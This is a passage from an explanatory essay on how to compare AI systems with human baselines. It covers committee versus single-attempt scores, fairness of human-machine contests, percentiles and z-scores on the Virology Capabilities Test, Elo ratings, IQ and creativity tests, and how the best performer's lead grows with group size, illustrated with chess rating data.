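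Pay and motivation are a separate source of dispute. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which a model and METR's professionals are equally likely to succeed. Its author concedes that the professionals weren't strongly motivated. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from hundreds of billions of minutes to 35.9 minutes. A measure this sensitive is very little help in judging where the model stood. The author's estimate of when models would reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026.

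### One person, an average or a committee

"The human score" on a test can be one person's result, the average of many people, the answer a group votes for, or the share of questions that at least one member of a group gets right. An AI system can also make one attempt or many. The table assumes that every attempt, by a person or a machine, is independent and has a 70% chance of being right.

| Human figure | Matching AI figure | Expected score |
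|---|---|---|
| One person | One attempt | 70% |
| Average of many people | Average of many attempts | 70% |
| Majority vote of five people | Majority vote of five attempts | 84% |
| At least one of five people is right | At least one of five attempts is right | 99.8% |

In this example, an AI system that gets 80% in single attempts beats the average person but loses to the committee of five. If the system could also vote over five attempts, it would get 94% and beat the committee.

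Real attempts aren't independent, so combining them usually helps less than it would if they were. People tend to get the same questions wrong, and a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts by o1 at each GPQA Diamond question, accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right makes sense when somebody can tell which attempt is right, for example by running a program against tests. An exam candidate can't hand in five answers and have the examiner pick the best.

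On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the human score depends heavily on whether teams are counted separately or together. In 2025 Epoch gave 23 of the problems to about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, who worked in eight teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The average team solved 19%. Together the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model at the time, solved 22%, which was above the team average but well below the combined score. A single attempt by the model should be compared with a single team's score, and the combined 35% with the share of problems the model solves in at least one of eight attempts. Because each team included several people, a mathematician working alone would probably have scored below 19%.

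ARC-AGI-3 has produced a mismatch in the other direction. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99% on its public games using two Claude models and their own harness. If a game scored below 80%, they reran it with the stronger model and kept the better result, whereas the people in the baseline had only their first run. The harness still made a large difference, since the same method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%, but part of each total comes from the reruns.

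### Equal conditions

People have complained about the conditions of human-machine contests since at least Deep Blue. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) sorts the complaints about games into seven kinds.

| Kind of fairness | What should be equal | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Information received | OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 could read the health of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on each |
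| Output | Possible actions, speed and precision | The same program chose a target directly, without moving a mouse |
| Experience | Time spent playing | AlphaGo Zero played far more games against itself than a person could in a lifetime |
| Knowledge | Reference material | Deep Blue had tables of openings and endgames |
| Compute | Computing power | A chess program tries out moves ahead, and a person may not use spare boards to do so |
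| Psychological | Exposure to fear, fatigue and stress | Kasparov had to rest and Deep Blue didn't |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world | People guess that coins are good and dragons are dangerous |

Contests between people have rules about input and output, such as weight classes and bans on drugs. Other differences between competitors usually count as skill. Spectators admire a chess player who calculates further ahead than the opponent, but some call a machine unfair for doing the same.

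Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is impossible unless the artificial player is essentially equivalent to a human, with a human body and a human past. If the person were given the machine's tables and search programs to even the contest, the same software would eventually choose the moves for both sides. Forbidding the machine anything that looks like calculation would leave it unable to play, because everything a computer does is calculation.

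The argument is convincing against using a game to decide whether a machine has human-level intelligence in general, but it is weaker against narrower comparisons. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do a job doesn't mind that it never gets tired, and Canaan and colleagues themselves note that superhuman speed may be very welcome outside games. For these comparisons, researchers need to choose conditions that fit the decision and state them openly.

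Small changes in test conditions may change the result. An early version of AlphaStar that could see all the visible parts of the StarCraft map at once beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. DeepMind then made the program move a camera around the map as people do, and MaNa won the public rematch. The rematch was a single match, so the camera may not have been the reason.

Memory has been the most disputed condition in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Letting a model remember seems fair, since a person remembers what they were thinking three moves ago. A harness that also tells the model how to investigate a game is harder to justify, because nobody coached the people. Burnell and colleagues would test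 the whole system, including any tools it comes with, though they admit this is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Cost is also one of the test conditions, and it matters especially when deciding whether to replace people. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score cost about $26,000, and its 99.9% score cost about $19,000. Under the standard harness at medium effort, the model cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because it took more actions to get through the games.

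Even when people and AI systems get equal time, which side does better can depend on how much time they get. METR's RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. METR compared 61 human experts with AI agents, which are models that can run code and work on their own. When each side had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts with the best one counting, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick progress and then levelled off, while the experts needed time to understand the problem and went on improving.

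The agents in that experiment are two years old. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that recent models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

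If three professionals have attempted a task, the best of them is on average at the 75th percentile of such professionals, so a model that beats all three may still be below the +2SD professional.

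## Turning a result into a percentile, a standard deviation or a rating

When people and an AI system have done the same task, researchers can compare the system's result with the people's results. The system's percentile is the percentage of people it outscored, and the normal curve converts that percentile into a z-score. Games produce wins and losses instead of test scores, so they require a rating system such as Elo.

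### Counting the people below

The percentile is a simple count:

percentile = 100 × (people with a lower score) / (people tested)

Suppose 100 randomly chosen adults take a test and an AI system outscores 80 of them. The system is at the 80th percentile of this sample, but another hundred adults might have put it at the 75th or the 86th. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, where p is the share of people outscored and n is the number tested:

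standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a system outscores 80 people in a sample of 100, the standard error of its percentile is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentile points. About 95% of samples give a result within two standard errors of the true figure, so the system's real position is probably between the 72nd and 88th percentiles. Halving that margin takes four times as many people.

The formula is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If the system outscores all 100 people, p is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a sample of 100 can't establish the percentile exactly. In such cases statisticians directly calculate which true percentiles could plausibly have produced the count. The margin of error also covers only chance in who took the test, so it leaves out the error that arises when the volunteers are unusually good at the task.

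Some percentiles in reports on AI compare a model with other AI systems' output rather than with people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of 72 machine-learning problems, many of them from public competitions that people entered. OpenAI scores a model's solution by its percentile among solutions that an AI system generated with extra computing time. A model at the 60th percentile has beaten 60% of those solutions, but readers can't infer from this how it would rank among human competitors.

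### From a percentile to a z-score

The inverse normal function, written Φ⁻¹, takes a percentile and returns the z-score that has that share of a normal curve below it. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.50) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) = +1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = +2. In spreadsheets, the function is NORM.S.INV.

The function uses only a person's rank, so it works for any distribution of raw scores. Someone at the 97.7th percentile gets +2 whether they scored slightly more than the average person or ten times as much. A z-score calculated from the raw scores can differ from this value, as it did in the town where most residents had never played.

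Treating the step from 0 to +1 SD as equal to the step from +1 to +2 makes sense only if skill would follow a normal curve when measured on a proper scale, and ranks alone can't show whether it would. This assumption doesn't affect a count of how many people are better than the system, but it matters a lot for a claim that AI is improving by a certain number of SDs a year.

The conversion also magnifies sampling error at the top. In a sample of 36 people, a system gains 0.07 SD when it goes from outscoring 18 people to outscoring 19, but 0.32 SD when it goes from 34 to 35. If it outscores all 36, its percentile is 100 and its converted score is infinite, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

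### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the few tests of AI systems with published percentiles among experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, built it to measure how well a model can help troubleshoot virus experiments. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image.

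For the human baseline, virologists declared their areas of expertise and received questions in those areas. They had not written or reviewed these questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio then compared each model with each expert on the questions that expert received. A model's percentile is the share of experts it beat.

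The published percentiles fit a group of 36 experts, since 34 of 36 is 94%, 32 of 36 is 89% and 27 of 36 is 75%. The last column of the table assumes 36 experts and gives a 95% confidence interval for each z-score.

| Model | Release | Score | Percentile of experts | z-score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 16.8% | 43 | −0.18 | −0.6 to +0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61 | +0.28 | −0.2 to +0.7 |
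| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69 | +0.50 | 0.0 to +1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75 | +0.67 | +0.2 to +1.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89 | +1.23 | +0.6 to +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81 | +0.88 | +0.4 to +1.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94 | +1.55 | +0.9 to +2.5 |

On the central estimate, o3 was better than nearly all the virologists but worse than the +2SD virologist. The range runs from slightly below +1SD to well above +2SD.

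In the table, larger gains in score don't always mean larger gains in percentile. The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7 points more than the first and overtook about two more experts. o1 then scored only 1.8 points more and overtook about five. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored o1 on the whole test but beat fewer of the experts. This can happen because the percentile combines several dozen separate comparisons, each with an expert who answered a different set of questions. A model may do well overall and badly on the sets where the experts were strong.

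Luck also affects scores on short question sets. If an expert answers 20 questions with a 22% chance of getting each one right, chance alone will typically move the score by about 9 percentage points. The experts' scores are therefore more spread out than their skill, and a z-score based on them understates how far a good model is ahead of the typical virologist.

Published figures for the same model also vary a little. AI Frontiers put Gemini 1.5 Pro at the 67th percentile instead of the 61st, which would raise its z-score from +0.28 to +0.44. Developers have not always published the information readers need to judge such differences. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human baseline, while the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave no confidence intervals.

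The human average was only 22.1%. Each answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus, while models are surprisingly good at it. The percentiles compare the models with individual virologists working alone, but a model that has read the whole literature is more like a committee, and a committee of virologists might also have scored far above 22.1%.

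### A rate of 0.9 SD a year

A forum commenter fitted a straight line through the z-scores in the table, leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that models were gaining about 0.90 SD a year on virologists. The arithmetic is correct, but the commenter dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, five months before OpenAI released it. With the right date, the rate is about 1.1 SD a year. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held the record for a few weeks, lowers it to about 1.0.

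A rate of roughly one SD a year is therefore a fair summary of the period from late 2023 to April 2025. It is based on a handful of models, one small group of experts, and the assumption that virologists' skill is normally distributed.

The series of percentiles ends with newer models, some of which outscored every expert who had taken the test. TakeOverBench's tracker *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat all the experts. GPT-5.5 was the second, scoring 52.0% when SecureBio tested a pre-release version in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat them all, with a score of about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In September, OpenAI reported 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but gave no percentile.

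A model that beats everyone is at the 100th percentile of the sample and has no finite z-score, but the result still sets a lower limit. A model at the 92nd percentile of virologists would have about a 5% chance of beating all 36 in the sample, so GPT-5.5 is very probably above the 92nd percentile, or +1.4 SD. That limit is lower than the +1.55 SD estimated for o3, a much weaker model. The method no longer shows progress for models this good.

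A system that beats every expert is at the 100th percentile, which converts to an infinite number of standard deviations. A common way to avoid this is to assume that half a person did better than the system. If the system beats all 36 experts, this gives 36.5/37, or +2.2 SD. If it beats all 360, this gives +3.0 SD. The result depends only on how many people took the test, so every later model that beats them all gets the same one.

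If the trend of 0.9 SD a year had continued, GPT-6 Astra would be at about +2.8 SD, a level that one virologist in 390 exceeds. SecureBio would have to test about 270 randomly chosen virologists for an even chance of including one that good. Nobody has checked the trend this way, and extending it further would mean forecasting a level of skill that nobody in the sample has.

Raw scores still rose after o3, by 14 points in about seventeen months, compared with 27 points in the seventeen months before it. Progress may have slowed, the remaining questions may be harder, or some of the answer keys may be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the keys. The comparison is also slightly inexact because Astra's score excludes questions it refused to answer.

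In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai acknowledges that models are close to the maximum score on many biology tests and that measuring them beyond the level of human experts will require new tools. SecureBio now publishes an index that combines a model's scores on its biology tests. The index can keep rising after a model has outscored every expert, but it doesn't measure how many people are above or below a model.

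### Elo ratings

In a game there may be no score to rank, only results against particular opponents. The Elo system gives every player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
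|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected result. With a multiple of 10, which is usual for strong chess players, beating someone rated 200 points lower raises a player's rating by 2.4 points, and losing to them lowers it by 7.6.

Turning the formula round gives a rating from a match, where s is the share of points won:

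d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

Deep Blue took 3.5 points out of 6 from Garry Kasparov in 1997, so s is 0.583 and d is +58. Kasparov was rated about 2800, which puts Deep Blue's rating for the match at about 2860. The year before, it took 2 points out of 6, so d is −120 and its rating was about 2680. These estimates are very rough. If Kasparov had won the last game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue would have scored 2.5 out of 6 and its rating would have been about 2740, which is 117 points lower.

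Like the z-score, the formula fails at the top of the scale. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, so its score s is 1 and the rating difference d is infinite. A program can get a finite rating only if its opponents sometimes score against it.

Converting an Elo rating to a percentile also requires the ratings of a comparison group. A program rated 1800 should score 76% against an opponent rated 1600, but its percentile depends on the share of players rated below 1800, which differs between groups.

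### Chess engines and chess players

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 to every chess player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Ratings from two groups who never play each other therefore can't be compared, even when the numbers are similar.

In chess, people get their ratings by playing people, while published ratings of chess programs, known as engines, come from games between engines on standard hardware. The best engines are rated 3600 or more and a world champion about 2800, but the difference is not a reliable measure of the engines' lead because few games connect the two scales. Matches between engines and leading players largely stopped in the 2000s, after the engines had become too strong.

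A chain of opponents allows an indirect comparison. Strong players could play a weak engine, which plays a slightly better engine, and so on up to the best. Suppose the chain has nine links of 100 points each, and each measurement is typically off by 30 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the total error is about 30 × √9, or 90 points. Playing more games would reduce it.

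An error that all the links share adds up along the chain. If engines beat each other slightly more reliably than people with the same difference in skill would, so that each 100-point gap is really worth 90, the chain overstates a 900-point lead by 90 points, however many games the engines play. The Elo formula can also cause a shared error, because it is an approximation. It implies that if A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, A will score 76% against C, but real players' results don't always fit this pattern. The International Chess Federation has long treated most gaps of more than 400 points as exactly 400, because the formula is unreliable for mismatches.

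Draws shrink the rating gaps between the strongest chess engines. Chess seems to be a draw with good play, and White has a small advantage from moving first. Suppose an engine can always hold a draw with White but loses every game with Black. It scores 25% even against a perfect opponent, which corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points. The gap can't be larger than that, however much better the perfect player is. Organisers of engine matches avoid this limit by starting games from unbalanced positions, but then the ratings depend on the positions they choose.

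One advantage of engines as measuring instruments is that a fixed version, given the same computing time, will always play equally well. A rating of 2400, by contrast, may mean something different today than it did fifty years ago, because the players have changed.

### Average results or a contest rating

Programming contests also give ratings, and AI systems can enter under much the same rules as people. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 problems from contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. Contestants look for good solutions to tasks such as planning delivery routes, where no one can compute the best possible answer. About 1,000 people enter each contest, and some refine their programs for up to two weeks.

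AtCoder converts a contestant's rank in each contest into a "performance", a number on an Elo-like scale that usually falls between 0 and 3500. A contestant's overall score can be the average of these performances or AtCoder's official rating, which gives extra weight to the best ones. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, as they did for these models, which had no chance to refine their programs over a long session.

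| | Average performance | Rating | Share of performances at 1600 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1044 | 1456 | 5% |
| o4-mini | 841 | 1194 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1373 | 5% |
| Average human contestant | 1260 | 1414 | 23.8% |

o3's rating put it slightly above the average contestant and ahead of about 57% of active users, but its average performance was more than 200 points below the average contestant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did marginally worse than o4-mini on average, yet its rating was 179 points higher. Gemini had reached 1600 on two of the 40 problems, while o4-mini had reached it on none.

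Imajuku and colleagues recommend judging AI systems by their average rather than their rating. AtCoder designed its rating to stop people from submitting only when they expect to do well, and to reward them for trying risky ideas. When every AI system has to attempt the same problems, none can pick its contests, so the rating adds little information. A single brilliant result can also raise the rating enough to make a system look better overall than it is.

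I find the argument persuasive for ranking models against each other.

 

The comparison with people is less reliable, because human contestants choose which contests to enter and probably favour the kinds they are good at. This would raise their average performance, so the 216-point gap between o3 and the average contestant may be somewhat too large.

### IQ scores for AI systems

An IQ is a percentile that has gone through the inverse normal function and received a new label:

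IQ = 100 + 15 × z

The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a sample of people, called the norm group, and ranks their results. The +2SD human in that group has an IQ of 130.

Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives AI models two tests of this kind. One is a set of 35 visual puzzles that the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, has put online. A Mensa member wrote the other, which has never been online. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one.

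The first score is at the 99th percentile, above the +2SD human, and the second is at about the 86th. The most likely reason for the 20-point gap is that o3 had seen the public puzzles, or discussions of them, during training. The unpublished test may also be harder than its scoring allows for. Either way, the lower score is the better guide to how o3 handled new puzzles. The highest possible score on the Norwegian test is 145, so later models can beat o3's score by at most nine points.

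Even a score on unpublished puzzles may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. People who are good at visual puzzles also tend to have larger vocabularies, better memories and better marks at school, so a 25-minute puzzle test can indicate something about abilities it doesn't measure. But an AI system can be excellent at one of these things and poor at another, so an IQ of 116 on puzzles is weak evidence of how it would do at anything else.

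Some IQ tests include a memory task in which people repeat a string of digits. A typical adult manages about seven, while a language model can copy back hundreds. Extrapolating the test's norms to that result would give the model an IQ in the thousands, which would not meaningfully measure its intelligence.

Norms also depend on the test-taker being mostly new to this kind of puzzle and working under a time limit. A model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, and a time limit set for people hardly constrains it.

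### Creativity tests

Psychologists use short standard tests to measure one part of creativity, the ability to come up with many varied ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object, and in the Divergent Association Task, they name ten words whose meanings differ from each other as much as possible. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave both tests to 14 models in February and March 2025, including versions of GPT-4, Claude, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek.

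On the Alternative Uses Task, every model did better on average than the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' responses reached the level of the top 10% of people. If the models' responses had been distributed like people's, 10% would have reached that level.

Both findings can be true if the models' responses cluster a little above the human average. Suppose the average response were half an SD better than the average person's. The top tenth of people starts at +1.28 SD. For only 0.28% of responses to reach that level, their spread would have to be about 0.28 of a human SD, assuming a normal curve. The models would then be reliably decent and almost never outstanding. However, the same model given the same prompt could produce anything from below-average to original answers.

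Other researchers have placed models much higher. Haase and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4 scored in the top 1% of people for originality and number of ideas on the Torrance tests, an older set of creativity tasks. In their own experiment, GPT-4 did worse than in previous studies, and they found no sign that models had become more creative over the preceding 18 to 24 months. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's results considerably, which may account for some of the disagreement. The models Haase and colleagues tested are nearly two years old.

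A model's percentile on these tests depends on which of its responses counts. About one response in 357 (0.28%) reaches the human top tenth. If responses were independent, someone who collected 1,000 of them would have a 94% chance of getting at least one that good, but would still have to recognise it.

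## The gap between the +2SD human and the best player

The +2SD human is two SDs above average in a group of any size, but the best player tends to be further above average in a larger group. The best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 SDs above average, and the best of a million is almost 5. An AI system that matches the +2SD human is therefore about half an SD below the best player in the smaller group and nearly three SDs below the best player in the larger one.

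### How the best score grows with the group

If skill follows a normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of people who score below a z-score of x, the chance that all N people in a group score below x is Φ(x)ᴺ. At x = +3, Φ(x) is 0.99865, so a group of 100 people has an 87% chance (0.99865¹⁰⁰) of containing nobody above +3 SD. For a group of 10,000, the chance is less than one in 700,000.

The expected maximum is the average score of the best person across many groups of the same size:

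expected maximum = N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance that the other N − 1 people all score below x. The factor of N is there because any of the N people could be the best. The integral has no simple general solution, so Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of approximating it by computer.

A rough shortcut comes from asking which score only one person in the group should exceed. Far from the average, the share of people above x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). Setting N × e^(−x²/2) equal to 1 gives:

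x ≈ √(2 ln N)

The shortcut √(2 ln N) overestimates the best player's score, because the share of people above x is closer to e^(−x²/2) divided by x√(2π). For 10,000 people it gives 4.29, but only about one group in twelve of that size would include anyone who scores that high. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) advises against the shortcut unless the group is "fantastically large" and recommends Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.5615/N) instead. Any spreadsheet can calculate this formula, and it is within about 0.03 SD of the right answer even for 50 people.

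| People competing | √(2 ln N) | Expected maximum (SD) | Lead over the +2SD human (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 | 1.85 |
| 1 million | 5.26 | 4.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 billion | 6.44 | 6.09 | 4.09 |
| 8 billion | 6.75 | 6.41 | 4.41 |

Going from 100 people to 1,000 raises the expected maximum by 0.73 SD, but going from a billion to ten billion raises it by only 0.36 SD.

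Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses the example of a profession with two million members, where the best person is about 5 SD above average. On a normal curve, the +2SD member ranks about 45,500th, someone at +3 SD about 2,700th, and someone at +4 SD about 63rd. In any field of more than about 18,000 people, the +2SD human is closer to the average person than to the best.

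These figures are averages. The typical variation around them is about 0.43 SD for the best of 100 people and 0.25 SD for the best of a million, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

Beating the best human is a much smaller achievement on a task that few people have tried. If only 100 people have ever played a new puzzle game, an AI system could beat all of them and still play worse than thousands of other people would if they took it up.

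### Participation and top performance in chess

Chess federations publish their players' ratings, so researchers can check whether larger groups have better champions. Charness and Gerchak (1996), in *Participation Rates and Maximal Performance*, calculated that for several common distributions the best score rises by about 0.7 SD each time the group becomes ten times larger, though on a normal curve the figure is closer to 0.5 SD for groups approaching a million. They used this rule to predict the rating gaps between the best players of different countries and between the best men and women, and their predictions came very close to the real gaps.

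Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009), in *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, tested the idea on German players. The German federation had more than 120,000 players, about 113,000 of them men, according to National Geographic's *Why are there so few female chess grandmasters?*. If 113,000 men and 7,000 women came from the same normal distribution, the best man would on average be about 0.6 SD ahead of the best woman. Bilalić and colleagues compared the 100 best men with the 100 best women and found that the difference between the numbers of male and female players alone predicted 96% of the gap.

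A simpler test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *What gender gap in chess?* (Ma, 2020) pooled the ratings of 19,064 adult Indian players, of whom 1,165 were women, and randomly split them into groups of 17,899 and 1,165, repeating this 100,000 times. On average, the larger group's top rating was 153 points higher than the smaller group's. The real gap between India's best man and best woman was 167 points, well within the range that the random splits produced.

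India may be an exception. A reader who repeated Ma's test for Russia found a gap of 230 points, which chance would almost never produce. The gaps in China, the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands were also too large to attribute to chance, but England's was not. *Sex differences in chess performance*, a study of tournament data, likewise found that participation rates did not fully explain the differences in ratings. *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026) notes that about 25% of rated players in Georgia are women, compared with 11% worldwide. The gap between the 50 best men and the 50 best women is slightly smaller there than worldwide, where it has averaged about 250 points since 1975, but it is still large.

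Kisida, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for the Queen's Gambit*, studied 106,398 young American players and found that boys' first reliable ratings were already 125 to 150 points higher than girls' over most of the range. Boys and girls then gained about equally from each further game. A difference in how many boys and girls play can't explain a gap in the middle of the distribution, so the initial gap is good evidence that the two groups did not start out with the same distribution of skill, though it doesn't show why.

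Kisida and colleagues also ran a simulation much like Ma's and concluded that group size explains very little of the gap in the top 1%. This part of their argument is weaker because they compared the two groups at fixed percentiles, such as the 99th, and the 99th percentile of a small group is on average about as high as that of a large one. Group size mainly affects how good the best individuals are, and those are the people Bilalić and colleagues compared.

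The dispute is about whether the smaller group is a random sample of the larger one, not about whether larger groups tend to have better champions. The same question arises whenever someone chooses N for the formula for the expected maximum. Howard reports that the international chess federation (FIDE) had 555 players on its first rating list and about 560,000 in July 2026. If the newcomers had been comparable with the original players, the formula predicts that the best player's lead over the average would have grown by about 1.7 SD. But the record rating has risen by only 97 points since 1972, from Bobby Fischer's 2785 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which is less than half of today's SD. The first list admitted only strong players, and most who joined later were never likely to challenge for the title. N should therefore be the number of people who have seriously tried to become good at the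 task, not the number who have attempted it, which can be hundreds of times larger.

### The spread of chess ratings

Chess ratings make it possible to measure the gap instead of deriving it. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, summarises FIDE's list for September 2025, which had 203,191 players with an average rating of 1743 and an SD of 225. The +2SD rating is therefore:

1743 + 2 × 225 = 2193

The +2SD player's rating of 2193 is just short of the 2200 that FIDE requires for Candidate Master, the lowest of its open titles. Carlsen, the top player, was rated 2839, which is 4.9 SD above the average and 646 points, or 2.9 SD, above the +2SD player. By the Elo formula, the +2SD player would score about 2.4% against Carlsen, equivalent to about five draws and 95 losses in a hundred games, and about 93% against the average player on the list.

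The gap is very different for another group of chess players. For *Analyzing Gender Gap in Chess*, Molas (2023) downloaded FIDE's ratings two years earlier and removed juniors and inactive players. The remaining 114,580 players had a slightly lower average rating and a much larger SD.

| | FIDE list, September 2025 | Active adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 203,191 | 114,580 |
| Average rating | 1743 | 1712 |
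| SD | 225 | 321 |
| +2SD rating | 2193 | 2354 |
| Carlsen's rating | 2839 | about 2835 |
| Carlsen's z-score | +4.9 | +3.5 |
| Gap in points | 646 | 481 |
| Gap in SDs | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Expected score of the +2SD player against Carlsen | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| Top rating predicted by a normal curve | 2764 | about 3130 |

Carlsen moved from 3.5 to 4.9 SD above average without becoming noticeably better at chess, probably mainly because of a rule change. In 2024 FIDE raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400 and gave extra points to everyone rated below 2000. According to vladchess's *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, these players gained 40% of the difference between their rating and 2000, so someone rated 1500 went up to 1700 and someone rated 1900 to 1940. This brought the lower ratings closer together and reduced the SD, while ratings at the top stayed the same. Anyone who used SDs to measure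 a chess engine's lead over the +2SD human would have seen that lead jump in 2024 because of the rule change.

Neither group follows a normal curve. With an average of 1743 and an SD of 225, a normal curve would put about 6% of players below 1400, but FIDE lists no one below that rating, and vladchess shows many players clustered just above it. The two meanings of "+2SD" also give different ratings. FIDE's August 2025 list, which was almost identical to September's, had 1,306 grandmasters, 2,433 international masters and 4,762 FIDE masters, and the median rating in each of these groups was above 2200. The top halves of the three groups together make up 2.1% of all players, and most of the remaining grandmasters and international masters must also be above 2193, the rating two SDs above the average. So probably more than 3% of players are rated above 2193, and the player at the 97.7th percentile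 is stronger than that.

The normal curve predicts a best rating of 2764 for the 2025 list, 75 points below Carlsen's. The best of 200,000 people typically lands about 60 points above or below the prediction, but the error is hard to attribute to one exceptional champion alone, because the list also had ten players rated 2751 or higher and the curve predicts fewer than one. For the 2023 group, the curve predicts a champion almost 300 points stronger than Carlsen. The table of expected maxima is a reasonable guide to how the gap grows with the number of competitors, but ratings or scores for the actual best player, if they exist, are much better evidence of the gap than the formula.

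Expressing the gap in points avoids some of these problems. *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2015) describes a unit proposed by László Mérő, equal to the difference in skill at which the stronger player scores 75%, or about 200 Elo points. In chess, 11 of these units separate an adult beginner, rated about 600, from a world champion. The gap between the +2SD player and Carlsen in 2025 was 3.2 units, so a program that had improved from beginner to the +2SD level would still have had nearly 30% of the distance to Carlsen left to cover. Regan puts shogi, or Japanese chess, at 14 units and Go at more than 20. A gap of three SDs may therefore mean a more one-sided game in Go than in chess.

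### Small differences in skill and large differences in output

Ratings and z-scores measure skill, but people often care more about output, such as the number of papers a scientist publishes. A moderate lead in skill can produce an enormous lead in output.

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley studied the publications of researchers in large laboratories. According to AI Impacts' summary, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Shockley proposed that publishing a paper depends on eight factors whose effects multiply, such as the ability to choose a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write it up and respond to criticism. On this account, a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight would publish about 26 times as many papers (1.5⁸).

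The gap in output between the +2SD human and the best person depends on the shape of the distribution. The table compares the +2SD human, here at the 97.7th percentile, with someone whose output only one person in a million exceeds.

| Distribution of output | Output of the one-in-a-million person compared with the +2SD human |
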